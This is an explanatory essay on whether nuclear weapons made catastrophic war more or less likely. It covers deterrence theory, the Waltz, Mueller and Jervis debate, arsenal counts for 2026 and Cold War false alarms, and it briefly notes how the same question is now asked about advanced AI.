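# Did nuclear weapons make catastrophic war more likely, and does the comparison carry over to advanced AI?

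## What the question asks

The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, in August 1945. Nine states now have them, and the handful of people who control the largest arsenals could start a war that kills hundreds of millions. No one has exploded a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. Some scholars think the weapons frightened governments out of a third world war, while others think the world has been lucky and that its luck may not last. Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things when they ask whether nuclear weapons made catastrophic war more likely.

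### Possible, probable, inevitable

People arguing about the bomb often don't distinguish between the claims that it made catastrophic war possible, more probable, or inevitable. Each claim needs different evidence.

Catastrophic war, meaning a war that kills at least about 50 million people, was already possible before nuclear weapons. The Second World War killed roughly that many, almost entirely through conventional weapons, hunger and mass murder. Nuclear weapons made possible a billion-death war, one that kills a billion people or more, directly or through famine. They also made it possible to kill tens of millions of people in an afternoon, and no army in 1939 could have done either.

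Nuclear weapons added a new way for war to become catastrophic, but they did not necessarily make catastrophic war more likely. Fear of them may have kept Washington and Moscow from fighting a conventional war on the scale of the Second World War.

Inevitability is a stronger claim still. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, observes that even a very low yearly likelihood of nuclear war makes one nearly certain over enough years, as long as that likelihood never decreases. The arithmetic is correct, but if the yearly risk falls fast enough, the cumulative risk need never reach certainty, and nobody knows what the yearly risk will be in 2150. A person can therefore consistently believe that the bomb made catastrophic war more likely but not inevitable. A person can also consistently believe that the bomb made such a war less likely in any given decade, and that one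 will eventually happen anyway.

### A threshold and a counterfactual

The answer depends on how many deaths make a war catastrophic, because the bomb may have made wars with 50 million deaths rarer while making wars with a billion deaths a realistic possibility for the first time. It also depends on how likely such wars would have been in the same decades without the bomb, which has to be estimated because the historical record covers only a world with it.

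Estimates of the risk vary widely with the threshold chosen. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours, in *Nuclear weapons*, puts the chance of some nuclear war in the next hundred years at 20–50%, and the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at around 0.01%. Even definitions that sound alike can produce different estimates. In the group's collection of estimates, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave 0.92% a year for a nuclear detonation as an act of war and 0.28% for a nuclear exchange. No definition in that collection specifies a death toll above one million, so none of its figures is an estimate of catastrophic war. Scouras thinks a nuclear war could kill billions but sees no credible scenario in which it kills everyone.

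The counterfactual is harder because nobody can observe it. A fair version removes nuclear weapons but keeps everything else, including the Cold War, the alliances, the United Nations and the memory of 1945. It should also remove the weapons from every country, since a world in which only one side had the bomb is a different comparison and perhaps a more dangerous world. Scouras notes that periods with few war deaths typically follow major wars, so some of the quiet after 1945 might have come without nuclear weapons. He thinks a statistical comparison of war deaths before and after 1945 can establish a correlation at most.

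### Taking the probability apart

A great power is a state with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against its rivals. Let *W* be the chance that great powers go to war in a given year, and *N* the chance that such a war turns nuclear. Let *D* be the chance that a nuclear war passes the chosen threshold of deaths, and *C* the chance that a war which stays conventional passes it. The yearly probability of a catastrophic war between great powers is then

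*W* × [*N* × *D* + (1 − *N*) × *C*]

Without the bomb, *N* is zero and the probability is *W*₀ × *C*₀, where *W*₀ and *C*₀ are the values of *W* and *C* in a world without the bomb. The bomb made catastrophic war more likely only if the first expression is larger than *W*₀ × *C*₀.

Most of the dispute is about which of these quantities changed, and by how much. People who credit the bomb with keeping the peace argue that *W* is far below *W*₀. People who fear it point to *N*, which has to include wars that begin with a nuclear launch on a false alarm. How much each side has to prove depends on the threshold. At 50 million deaths, *C*₀ is well above zero, as the Second World War showed, and a large enough fall in *W* could outweigh the risk the bomb added. At a billion deaths, *C*₀ is close to zero (leaving biological weapons aside), so almost any chance of a large nuclear war increases the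 overall risk. How far rarer wars offset deadlier ones is a separate calculation.

The formula is a simplification that omits wars between nuclear states that are not great powers, such as India and Pakistan, unless others join in. Scouras would count such wars in any assessment of the larger risk, because a small nuclear war makes a large one more likely.

### What the weapons do

The Hiroshima bomb worked by fission. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split more nuclei. In a large enough mass of uranium, the reaction becomes explosive in about a millionth of a second. The bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT (15 kilotons). The heaviest conventional bombs of the Second World War carried less than ten tonnes of explosive.

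A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to set off a larger fusion explosion. The fission stage compresses and heats a second stage containing light elements such as hydrogen until their nuclei fuse and release energy. Fusion removed any practical limit on yield. Strategic weapons, the class that states aim at each other's homelands, range from 100 to 50,000 kilotons, according to 80,000 Hours.

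Current American warheads are near the bottom of that range. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, list 90 kilotons for the most common warhead on American submarines, 300 and 335 kilotons for those on land-based missiles, and 455 kilotons for the most powerful submarine warhead, which is about thirty times the Hiroshima yield. The United States also keeps bombs whose yield can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons.

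80,000 Hours describes an explosion over New York of 800 kilotons, the most common yield on Russian intercontinental missiles. Blast, heat or radiation kills almost everyone within 2.5 kilometres. Most residential buildings collapse out to 6.5 kilometres. At 10 kilometres, people in the line of sight suffer third-degree burns, and buildings and trees catch fire. The estimated death toll from this one warhead is up to about two million, not counting radioactive fallout downwind. If many cities burn, soot in the upper atmosphere could also cut harvests in countries that were not attacked.

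### Minutes to decide

In 1945 a bomber needed hours to reach its target, and its commanders could call it back. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, which a rocket carries above the atmosphere before it falls unpowered to its target. It covers the distance between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take less than half that time.

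Detecting a launch and checking that it is real take up part of the interval. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile launch within 90 seconds, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Russia and the United States require two independent detection methods to confirm an attack before they authorise retaliation. Officers must then reach the head of state and explain the options, which leaves minutes for the decision.

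Governments would have to decide quickly because an attack could destroy their missiles in fixed silos. If a government waits to see whether the warheads are real, it may lose those missiles. It can avoid this by launching on warning, before anything has landed, but the warning may be a computer fault. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

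### Deterrence and assured destruction

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Between nuclear states, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that lacks this capability has a reason to fire first in a crisis, while it still can, and its enemy has a reason to fire before it does. States usually secure the capability with submarines, because an attacker cannot easily find them all at sea.

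Scouras argues that a deterrent should be measured by the number of warheads that would reach their targets. He starts with the whole arsenal and subtracts the weapons in storage, then those that are neither ready to launch nor safe from attack. He then subtracts those that an enemy would destroy in a first strike, those that would malfunction, and those that defences would stop. The result can be a small fraction of the whole arsenal.

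Strategists have long disagreed about how many warheads must reach their targets to deter an attack. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, wanted to be sure that the United States could respond to an attack by destroying a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Supporters of minimum deterrence think an arsenal in the hundreds is enough, and cite China and, to a lesser extent, Britain and France as examples.

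Mutual assured destruction means that each of two enemies can destroy the other, no matter who strikes first. It exists whenever both sides have enough weapons that would survive an attack, with or without a treaty. In theory, neither side then has anything to gain by attacking.

Scouras writes, however, that deterrence depends on the risk that any nuclear use might escalate to a holocaust. In the formula, *W* is low because *N* and *D* are not zero, so a reform that makes nuclear war less terrible might make it easier to start. He thinks analysts often cannot tell whether a measure such as cutting arsenals would lower or raise the overall risk.

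### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda, who compile the yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use. The rest were retired weapons awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First test | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
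|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | none | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | no date given | none | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | none | 60 | 60 |
| World | | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

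"Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. All the figures are estimates, and the evidence is especially thin for Chinese and Indian deployments.

The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in 1986, according to 80,000 Hours. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

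### Why people ask it about AI

People now ask the same question about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. The comparison owes much to one sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signatories, among them the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, said the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, and they named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same order. The comparison was uneven from the start, because extinction is a higher threshold than a billion deaths, and Scouras thinks nuclear war cannot reach it. The argument revived in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the revival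 to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be ...*; the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that such worries were no reason to pause development or to build new global governance. Commentators also returned to the nuclear comparison, with opposing views. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, argued that the decades without nuclear use are a reason to fear AI more than the spread of nuclear weapons, while Gibbons (2026), in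 *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

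## The case that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war

The Second World War began 21 years after the First ended, and no third has begun in the 81 years since 1945. People who credit nuclear weapons with that peace think the weapons made *W*, the yearly chance of war between great powers, far lower than *W*₀, the chance in a world without them.

Waltz (1981), an American political scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, when the peace between the great powers was 35 years old. He pointed to two changes since 1945, nuclear weapons and a bipolar world in which the United States and the Soviet Union far outweighed everyone else. He thought bipolarity helped because each superpower knew exactly who threatened it, and neither depended much on allies whose loyalty it might misjudge. But bipolarity cannot be the whole explanation, because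 it ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the great powers have not fought each other in the 35 years since.

### Why an attacker expects to lose

Governments usually start wars because they expect to be better off for fighting. Suppose an attacker has a chance *p* of winning something worth *G*, and the war will cost it *L* whoever wins. Attacking pays if

*p* × *G* > *L*

When both sides have only conventional weapons, nobody knows *p* or *L* in advance, and governments tend to be optimistic about both. Waltz thought that neither Germany nor France tried very hard to avoid a general war in 1914, because each hoped to win even though it believed the two sides were evenly matched. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though it could hope to win only if several unlikely things happened: Germany had to defeat the Soviet Union, Japan had to hold a defensive line for a year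 or two, and the Americans had to tire of the war and accept a compromise. Waltz argued that leaders take such risks more readily when defeat seems distant and they expect it to do limited damage.

Nuclear retaliation makes *L* enormous, however well the attacker's army does. Even an attacker certain of victory, with *p* equal to 1, would lose more than it gained. The attacker can foresee this loss, because each strategic warhead that arrives can wreck a city, and estimating the damage requires no judgement about generals, morale or alliances. A government that expects to lose two cities when it would really lose ten should still stay at peace. That is why Waltz thought nuclear weapons made the miscalculations of 1914 much harder to repeat.

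The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who named these decades "the Long Peace" in a 1986 article, gave nuclear weapons part of the credit for a similar reason. According to an essay on E-International Relations, he believed that starting a war takes optimism, and that nuclear weapons made it hard to be optimistic. He also thought the superpowers' ability to keep each other under surveillance helped.

Waltz thought new technology upset the nuclear balance less than it had upset earlier military balances. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, its range and firepower made older battleships obsolete. Missiles don't fight each other, so a better American missile does not make a Russian one useless as long as the Russian one survives long enough to be fired.

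Nuclear weapons also weakened one old motive for conquest, the desire for security. Before 1914, Germany planned to invade France partly because it feared a war on two fronts and wanted to beat France before Russia could mobilise. A state that can punish any invader has less need to seize territory or strike first. Waltz also expected such states to be careful. He contrasted Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 expecting an easy victory, with Kennedy and Khrushchev, who acted cautiously during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

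The argument assumes that leaders weigh costs against gains and control their own weapons, so it does not cover wars that begin by accident. It also assumes that each side could still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Waltz remained confident in later writings. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990) he called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace". The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his later work, quotes him as writing that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". He added that if serious fighting did break out, a few well-chosen nuclear strikes would probably calm it down. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the first, since on his own account leaders are cautious because a nuclear war might have no limit. If they believed that a few warheads would end such a war quickly, they would have less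 reason to avoid it.

### Making the threat believable

Waltz's argument works best when a state is defending its own territory. The United States had also promised to defend West Berlin, an enclave about 100 miles inside the Soviet bloc, against conventional forces far larger than its own. If those forces took the city and the United States responded with an all-out nuclear attack, it would expect to lose its own cities, so Moscow could reasonably doubt that any president would order one.

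Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, answered this problem with what he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, explains this as the possibility that a crisis escalates even though neither side wants it to. On this view, a president can deter Moscow without convincing it that he would choose mutual destruction. He only has to enter a confrontation that could get out of hand through an accident, a misread signal or an officer who exceeds his orders. Even if Moscow doubts his resolve, it cannot rule out that kind of escalation, and gaining half a city is not worth even a small chance of losing everything.

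Schelling put a version of this idea to Kennedy in a memo during the Berlin crisis of 1961, which the historian Gavin describes in *Book Review Roundtable*. Schelling thought an early threat of full-scale nuclear war was neither wise nor believable, and he saw little use in firing nuclear weapons to win a battle around the city. If the United States used them at all, it should do so to raise the risk that Soviet leaders faced, with any damage to the target incidental. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy noted that the memo had made a deep impression on the president. Gavin points out that Soviet leaders might have mistaken a demonstration strike for the start of a general attack and fired their own weapons before they lost them.

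Kennedy felt the risk Schelling described. When he learned during the Cuban crisis that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union, he said, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." Jervis thinks fear of such errors dominated the bargaining over Cuba and made both sides more careful.

Schelling's threat works only while *N* is above zero, so anyone who credits it with keeping the peace has to accept that the peace depended on a continuing chance of nuclear war.

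Berlin also complicates the claim that nuclear weapons calmed crises, which has to account for any crises they created. Gavin thinks there would probably have been no Berlin crisis in those years without nuclear weapons, because the United States would have been unlikely to guarantee a city that it could not defend with conventional forces. He thinks the weapons may have caused the crisis, kept it from becoming a war, and prevented anyone from settling it.

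Jervis developed these ideas into a general theory in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, which is the subject of Gavin's roundtable. He argued that neither side can win an all-out war under mutual assured destruction. He predicted that superpowers in this position would stay at peace and have few crises, even if they distrusted each other and kept large armies. He also predicted that neither would press a bargaining advantage to the limit, and that the outcome of a dispute would depend little on who had more missiles or tanks.

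The argument still has defenders. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, an opinion essay from May 2026, suggests that NATO might now be at war with Russia over Ukraine if Russia had no nuclear weapons, an example in which the deterrent protects the invader. The essay also suggests that a third world war without nuclear weapons might kill more than 90 million people. It extrapolates this figure from only two data points, the about 15 million deaths in the First World War and the 40 or 50 million in the Second. Even if the figure is right, it is less than a tenth of a billion. It supports keeping the weapons to prevent another war on the scale of the Second World War, but it is a much weaker reason for risking a war that kills a billion people. The essay itself refers only to postponing the deadliest war for as long as possible.

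### Mueller's objection

The political scientist John Mueller rejected this account of the peace in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He pointed out that the bomb can be credited with the absence of a world war since 1945 only if there would have been one without it, and he thought there would not. In the terms used above, he believed that *L* was already far larger than *G* for both superpowers in 1945, and that nuclear weapons made an unattractive war even less attractive.

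Mueller's case rested partly on the memory of the Second World War. He quoted the American diplomat Averell Harriman, no admirer of Stalin, who said that the Soviet dictator was determined to avoid another long world war. The memory of the First World War had not prevented the Second, but Mueller answered that most countries had learnt the lesson. He thought the Second World War would probably never have happened if Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had been the only states able to start another war.

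The states that started the Second World War wanted to expand, and they lost. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started a world war, and both were largely content with what they had. Mueller remarked that, apart from the division of Germany, even Hitler might have been satisfied with the empire Stalin controlled at the end of the war.

He also argued that Soviet ideology favoured revolution, subversion and civil war over invading major powers. Some of his evidence is weak. For instance, he quotes Khrushchev's claim in his memoirs that the Soviet side had always considered war to be against its interests, but a retired Soviet leader might be expected to say that whether or not it was true. The American strategists he cites are better evidence, because they had no reason to flatter Moscow. George Kennan, who had shaped the American policy of containment, never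 believed that the Soviet Union would have attacked Western Europe, even without the nuclear deterrent.

### The American war economy

Mueller's strongest argument is that even if the Red Army had conquered Western Europe as far as the Atlantic, it could not have stopped the United States from mobilising behind two oceans and wearing its enemy down, as it did after 1941.

He reports that during the war the United States increased industrial production by 15 percent a year and farm output by 30 percent overall, although eight million of its fittest men had left the workforce. Some munitions plants closed before 1944 because the country was already making more than it needed. It ended the war with more than $90 billion in surplus war goods, 50 percent more than the federal government spent in 1946. American consumers spent 12 percent more in 1944 than in 1939.

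The Soviet leadership knew this capacity at first hand. During the war the United States sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 32,200 motorcycles, 1,966 locomotives and 16 million pairs of boots. It also sent 12,161 combat vehicles, more than Germany had in 1939, and over half a pound of food per Soviet soldier for each day of the war. According to the historian Adam Ulam, Stalin greatly respected American economic power, apart from the bomb, and believed that production figures directly measured a country's strength.

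Mueller argued that a Soviet Union that had conquered Western Europe would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with a great deal of territory but no way to prevent a long war. He doubted that Stalin would willingly have taken on an enemy able to fight such a war, or that Stalin even wanted Western Europe enough to try.

### Korea and the fifth floor

Mueller thought the Korean War supported his view. In 1950 the United States had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union, but this did not deter Stalin from at least acquiescing in North Korea's invasion of the South. The Americans fought back, he argued, because they remembered what had followed when they let aggression pass in the 1930s, a lesson unrelated to the bomb. Both superpowers learned from the war that a limited attack could grow into a much larger war, and Moscow never sponsored another invasion of the same kind.

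Mueller made a similar argument about Berlin, Cuba and the other Cold War crises. People who say that fear of nuclear war restrained leaders must believe, he argued, that those leaders would have let a crisis escalate if the worst they faced was a repeat of the Second World War. He compared nuclear war to jumping from the 50th floor of a building, and another world war without nuclear weapons to jumping from the 5th. The first is more terrifying, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

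Mueller then placed the peace in a longer trend. Holland gave up great-power politics in 1713 and Sweden in 1721. After 1945, with minor exceptions such as the Falklands War and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, the world's 48 wealthiest countries stopped fighting wars with each other. France and Germany had spent centuries fighting or preparing to fight, but by 1988 neither showed any sign of wanting another war. Nuclear weapons can hardly explain why Spain and Italy remained at peace. Nor do they explain why, by one count, none of the 43 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1980 was in the developed world. Mueller concluded that war between developed countries was becoming obsolete, much as duelling had.

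He did accept that nuclear weapons would probably make a major war less likely if another Hitler came to power or an extreme crisis broke out in Central Europe. He called this extra insurance against an unlikely calamity.

### Jervis's reply

Jervis replied in the same issue of *International Security*. He agreed that the Soviet Union was basically satisfied with its position, that Hitler had been exceptional, and that modern states had less to gain from war than earlier ones. But he argued that conventional weapons could not have had the same effect as nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war would destroy more, do so faster, and devastate both sides more evenly.

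The Second World War destroyed the German, Italian and Japanese governments, but most people in those countries survived, and their children by and large did well. In Jervis's view, whole countries had survived the kind of war that Mueller compared to a fall from the fifth floor, but it was far from clear to him that a society could recover from a nuclear war at all.

The destruction in the Second World War was also uneven. The countries that started the war lost, while those that resisted survived. Britain and France ended up worse off than before the war but better off than if they had given in to Hitler, so it made sense for them to fight. Jervis thought the Russians might even consider the power and prestige they won worth their enormous losses. Without nuclear weapons, an ambitious state could make a similar calculation before going to war. But he argued that the winner of an all-out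 nuclear war would regret having fought as much as the loser would.

Speed matters because conventional wars do most of their damage slowly. A government that starts one can tell itself that it will negotiate if the losses become too great. In a nuclear war the damage might be complete within hours, and nobody could count on having time to bargain.

Jervis also questioned whether a conventional war had to be long. Germany in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967 won quickly, and for many years most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could overrun Western Europe without heavy losses. If that had happened, he suggested, the United States might have made peace rather than fight another war like the Second World War. Without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept searching for weapons and tactics that promised a quick victory, and one of them might eventually have thought it had found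 them. He was not reassured that both superpowers were satisfied with the status quo, because satisfied states have fought before when each was alarmed by the other's efforts to protect itself.

### Weighing the two explanations

The point about short wars is the most damaging to Mueller's argument because his own history supports it. He says governments started both world wars because they thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. His argument therefore depends on leaders continuing to believe for decades that any large war would be long. He admits that the lessons of 1945 could fade as new generations came to power, but nuclear weapons would remain just as destructive.

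Mueller's explanation is better for the early years. Austin Long, a nuclear policy adviser at the Pentagon who contributed to Gavin's roundtable, infers from Jervis's book that the Soviet Union did not have a survivable retaliatory force until between 1962 and 1972. Mutual second-strike capability therefore cannot explain the first 17 years of peace. For part of that time only the United States had the bomb, and it still did not attack. Mueller notes that General Omar Bradley and others opposed a preventive atomic war. They feared a conventional war, as his explanation predicts, because they expected the Soviet army to respond by invading Western Europe, starting another long and bloody struggle.

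The memory of 1945 may thus have done more to keep the peace at first, and nuclear weapons more as that memory faded. This cannot be tested by rerunning events, but if it is right, the bomb contributes more to peace now than it did in 1950, unless rich countries have permanently lost interest in fighting each other. Some historians would still give politics most of the credit, even for the later decades. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Ability of nuclear deterrence to defuse crises exaggerated* summarises Gavin's 2012 book *Nuclear Statecraft* as attributing the Cold War peace less to deterrence than to the underlying politics. Whether the record since 1945 shows any real decline in war is a statistical question.

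### Why the arms race continued

Jervis's predictions about nuclear-armed states did not all come true. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to the roundtable, points out that if leaders had accepted his theory, they would have kept small arsenals and modest armies and not pursued missile defence. American leaders instead sought nuclear superiority and planned for limited nuclear wars, and in 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty that restricted missile defences. Stephen Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, still accepts the core logic of deterrence, but he notes that the United States pays for a huge navy and air force even though it could devastate any attacker. Tannenwald nonetheless thinks the theory was right about the most important thing, because the superpowers never fought each other and nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

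Jervis blamed the arms race on military planners who, out of habit, kept treating nuclear weapons like conventional ones, as if having more must be an advantage. A later group of scholars thinks the planners had good reasons. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom the roundtable quotes, argue that an arsenal that could survive an attack today may not survive one in twenty years, because technology is making it easier to destroy an enemy's weapons. Rich states can keep their forces safe, but only with considerable cost and effort. Brendan Green describes the Cold War balance as more delicate than Jervis allowed. Green and Long have shown that American intelligence made Soviet forces more vulnerable than scholars had known.

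Long's contribution to the roundtable draws on Soviet evidence. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, yet according to a declassified American review, the force was highly vulnerable to surprise attack. In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry estimated that the country's strategic missile forces could hit 80 targets in retaliation. He expected the number to reach 150 by 2000, still short of the 200 that Soviet planners thought necessary.

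Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, said the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms for a generation or two, because modern weapons depended on computers and it had too few. The Soviet Union was already spending perhaps 16 to 25 percent of its economic output on the military competition, against 7 or 8 percent at most in the United States. Soviet officials also worried that if the general secretary died in a first strike, nobody would have clear authority to retaliate. They built a semi-automatic system called Perimetr, which leaders could activate in advance so that a launch would need no further order.

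The critics' explanation requires leaders to be alarmed when their capacity to retaliate falls from 200 strikes to 80, even though 80 would still be a catastrophe for the enemy. The Soviet documents suggest that some leaders were alarmed by such losses. That helps explain why the arms race continued, but it doesn't show that deterrence was failing. Even on the most pessimistic Soviet estimate, an American president planning a first strike would have had to accept the destruction of 80 targets in his own country, and it is hard to name a gain that would have been worth that.

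Charles Glaser, who defends much of Jervis's theory in the same roundtable, explains why technically capable superpowers should be able to preserve their deterrents. Warheads are extremely destructive, cheap for a superpower, and can be put on mobile launchers. A retaliating state needs to hit a few hundred targets at most to ruin its enemy's society. If it has 7,000 warheads and each surviving warhead can destroy one target, an attacker has to eliminate more than 97 percent of them to hold the retaliation below 200 targets. Glaser accepts that good enough technology could overcome these advantages, and that competition may be more intense than Jervis expected if states are less sure they can protect their forces.

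The Soviet evidence is a bigger problem for Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons made the consequences of war so clear that neither side would need fine calculations. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983, had thousands of warheads but still feared that the Americans were planning a surprise attack, and he ordered the KGB to watch for signs of one.

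## The case that nuclear weapons made catastrophic war more likely

Andropov's fear of a surprise attack shows how two governments that both wanted to avoid nuclear war might still have started one. Waltz's argument covers governments that go to war because they expect to gain. People who think the bomb made catastrophic war more likely worry mostly about wars that nobody would choose, set off by a computer fault, a panicking officer or a crisis that neither side can stop. These dangers raise *N*, the chance that a conflict turns nuclear. Nuclear weapons can also raise *W*, because a state may attack a rival to stop it from getting the bomb, or feel safe enough with its own bomb to start smaller wars.

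### False warning under a short deadline

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar had picked up what appeared to be a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, but was part of a rocket falling out of orbit. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes Odom as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

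False alarms are unavoidable, because a detector sensitive enough to catch every missile launch will also react to other things. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that in the 18 months to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have meant an attack on North America. If the commander of the warning system thinks a threat is possible, officers convene a threat assessment conference, which includes people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They held four in those 18 months. The last step is a missile attack conference, which includes the president. The senators reported that nobody had ever convened one.

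The more likely an attack seemed before an alarm, the more seriously officers take the alarm. Suppose an alarm is 10,000 times more likely if an attack is under way than if it is not. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack might be one in a million, the alarm raises it to only about 1%. In a crisis, when the chance might already be one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why harmless false alarms in quiet times are weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis.

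The time available to check an alarm matters as much as how reliable the alarm is. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, thought safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when launching under attack became an established option in American war plans. Before then, officers expected to confirm that an attack was under way or had already happened.

### Why careful organisations still have accidents

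The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. This happens when the parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads faster than people can work out what is wrong. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can fail.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested this idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the more hopeful theory that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without error if they put safety first, back up every component and learn from their mistakes.

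A false alarm on 3 June 1980 illustrates Perrow's point about safety devices. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, constantly sent messages to other command posts to test the lines. According to Hart and Goldwater, these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own staff saw nothing wrong, because they had no display of what they were sending.

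The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, because the takeoff was part of a procedure already under way. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack reappeared on the screens, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Sagan thought such alarms could have ended much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if tense relations had made officers more nervous. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises his argument that defence officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a person who loaded the wrong tape, and avoided asking whether the command system was badly designed. Each alarm that ended safely could also persuade them that the system was foolproof.

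Nuclear forces also face what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. A weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use, and never otherwise. Locks and codes make unauthorised use harder, but they could also prevent retaliation if an attack killed the people who held the codes. Giving more officers launch authority solves that problem but increases the danger that one of them will act alone.

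However, an accident need not lead to war. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles from one American base to another. This was a serious failure of control, but no foreign government had reason to see it as an attack. Accidents are far more dangerous during a confrontation, so their contribution to *N* depends heavily on how often leaders get into confrontations.

### The NORAD alarm of November 1979

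The best-documented false alarm occurred on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, attack-simulation software that NORAD was using to test its computers had somehow passed into the live warning display. No one had simply loaded the wrong tape, as the common name "training-tape incident" suggests. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce exactly what had gone wrong.

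The false attack appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon at the same time. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter what had stopped the alarm, in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed these contradictions within a minute because they received some of the sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Brown wrote that the conference correctly judged the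 warning false less than six minutes after the first alert.

Accounts of the incident conflict. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on increased alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. In a later collection, the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was responsible for the system, so he had a motive to reassure the president, but others in the government could check the facts he reported.

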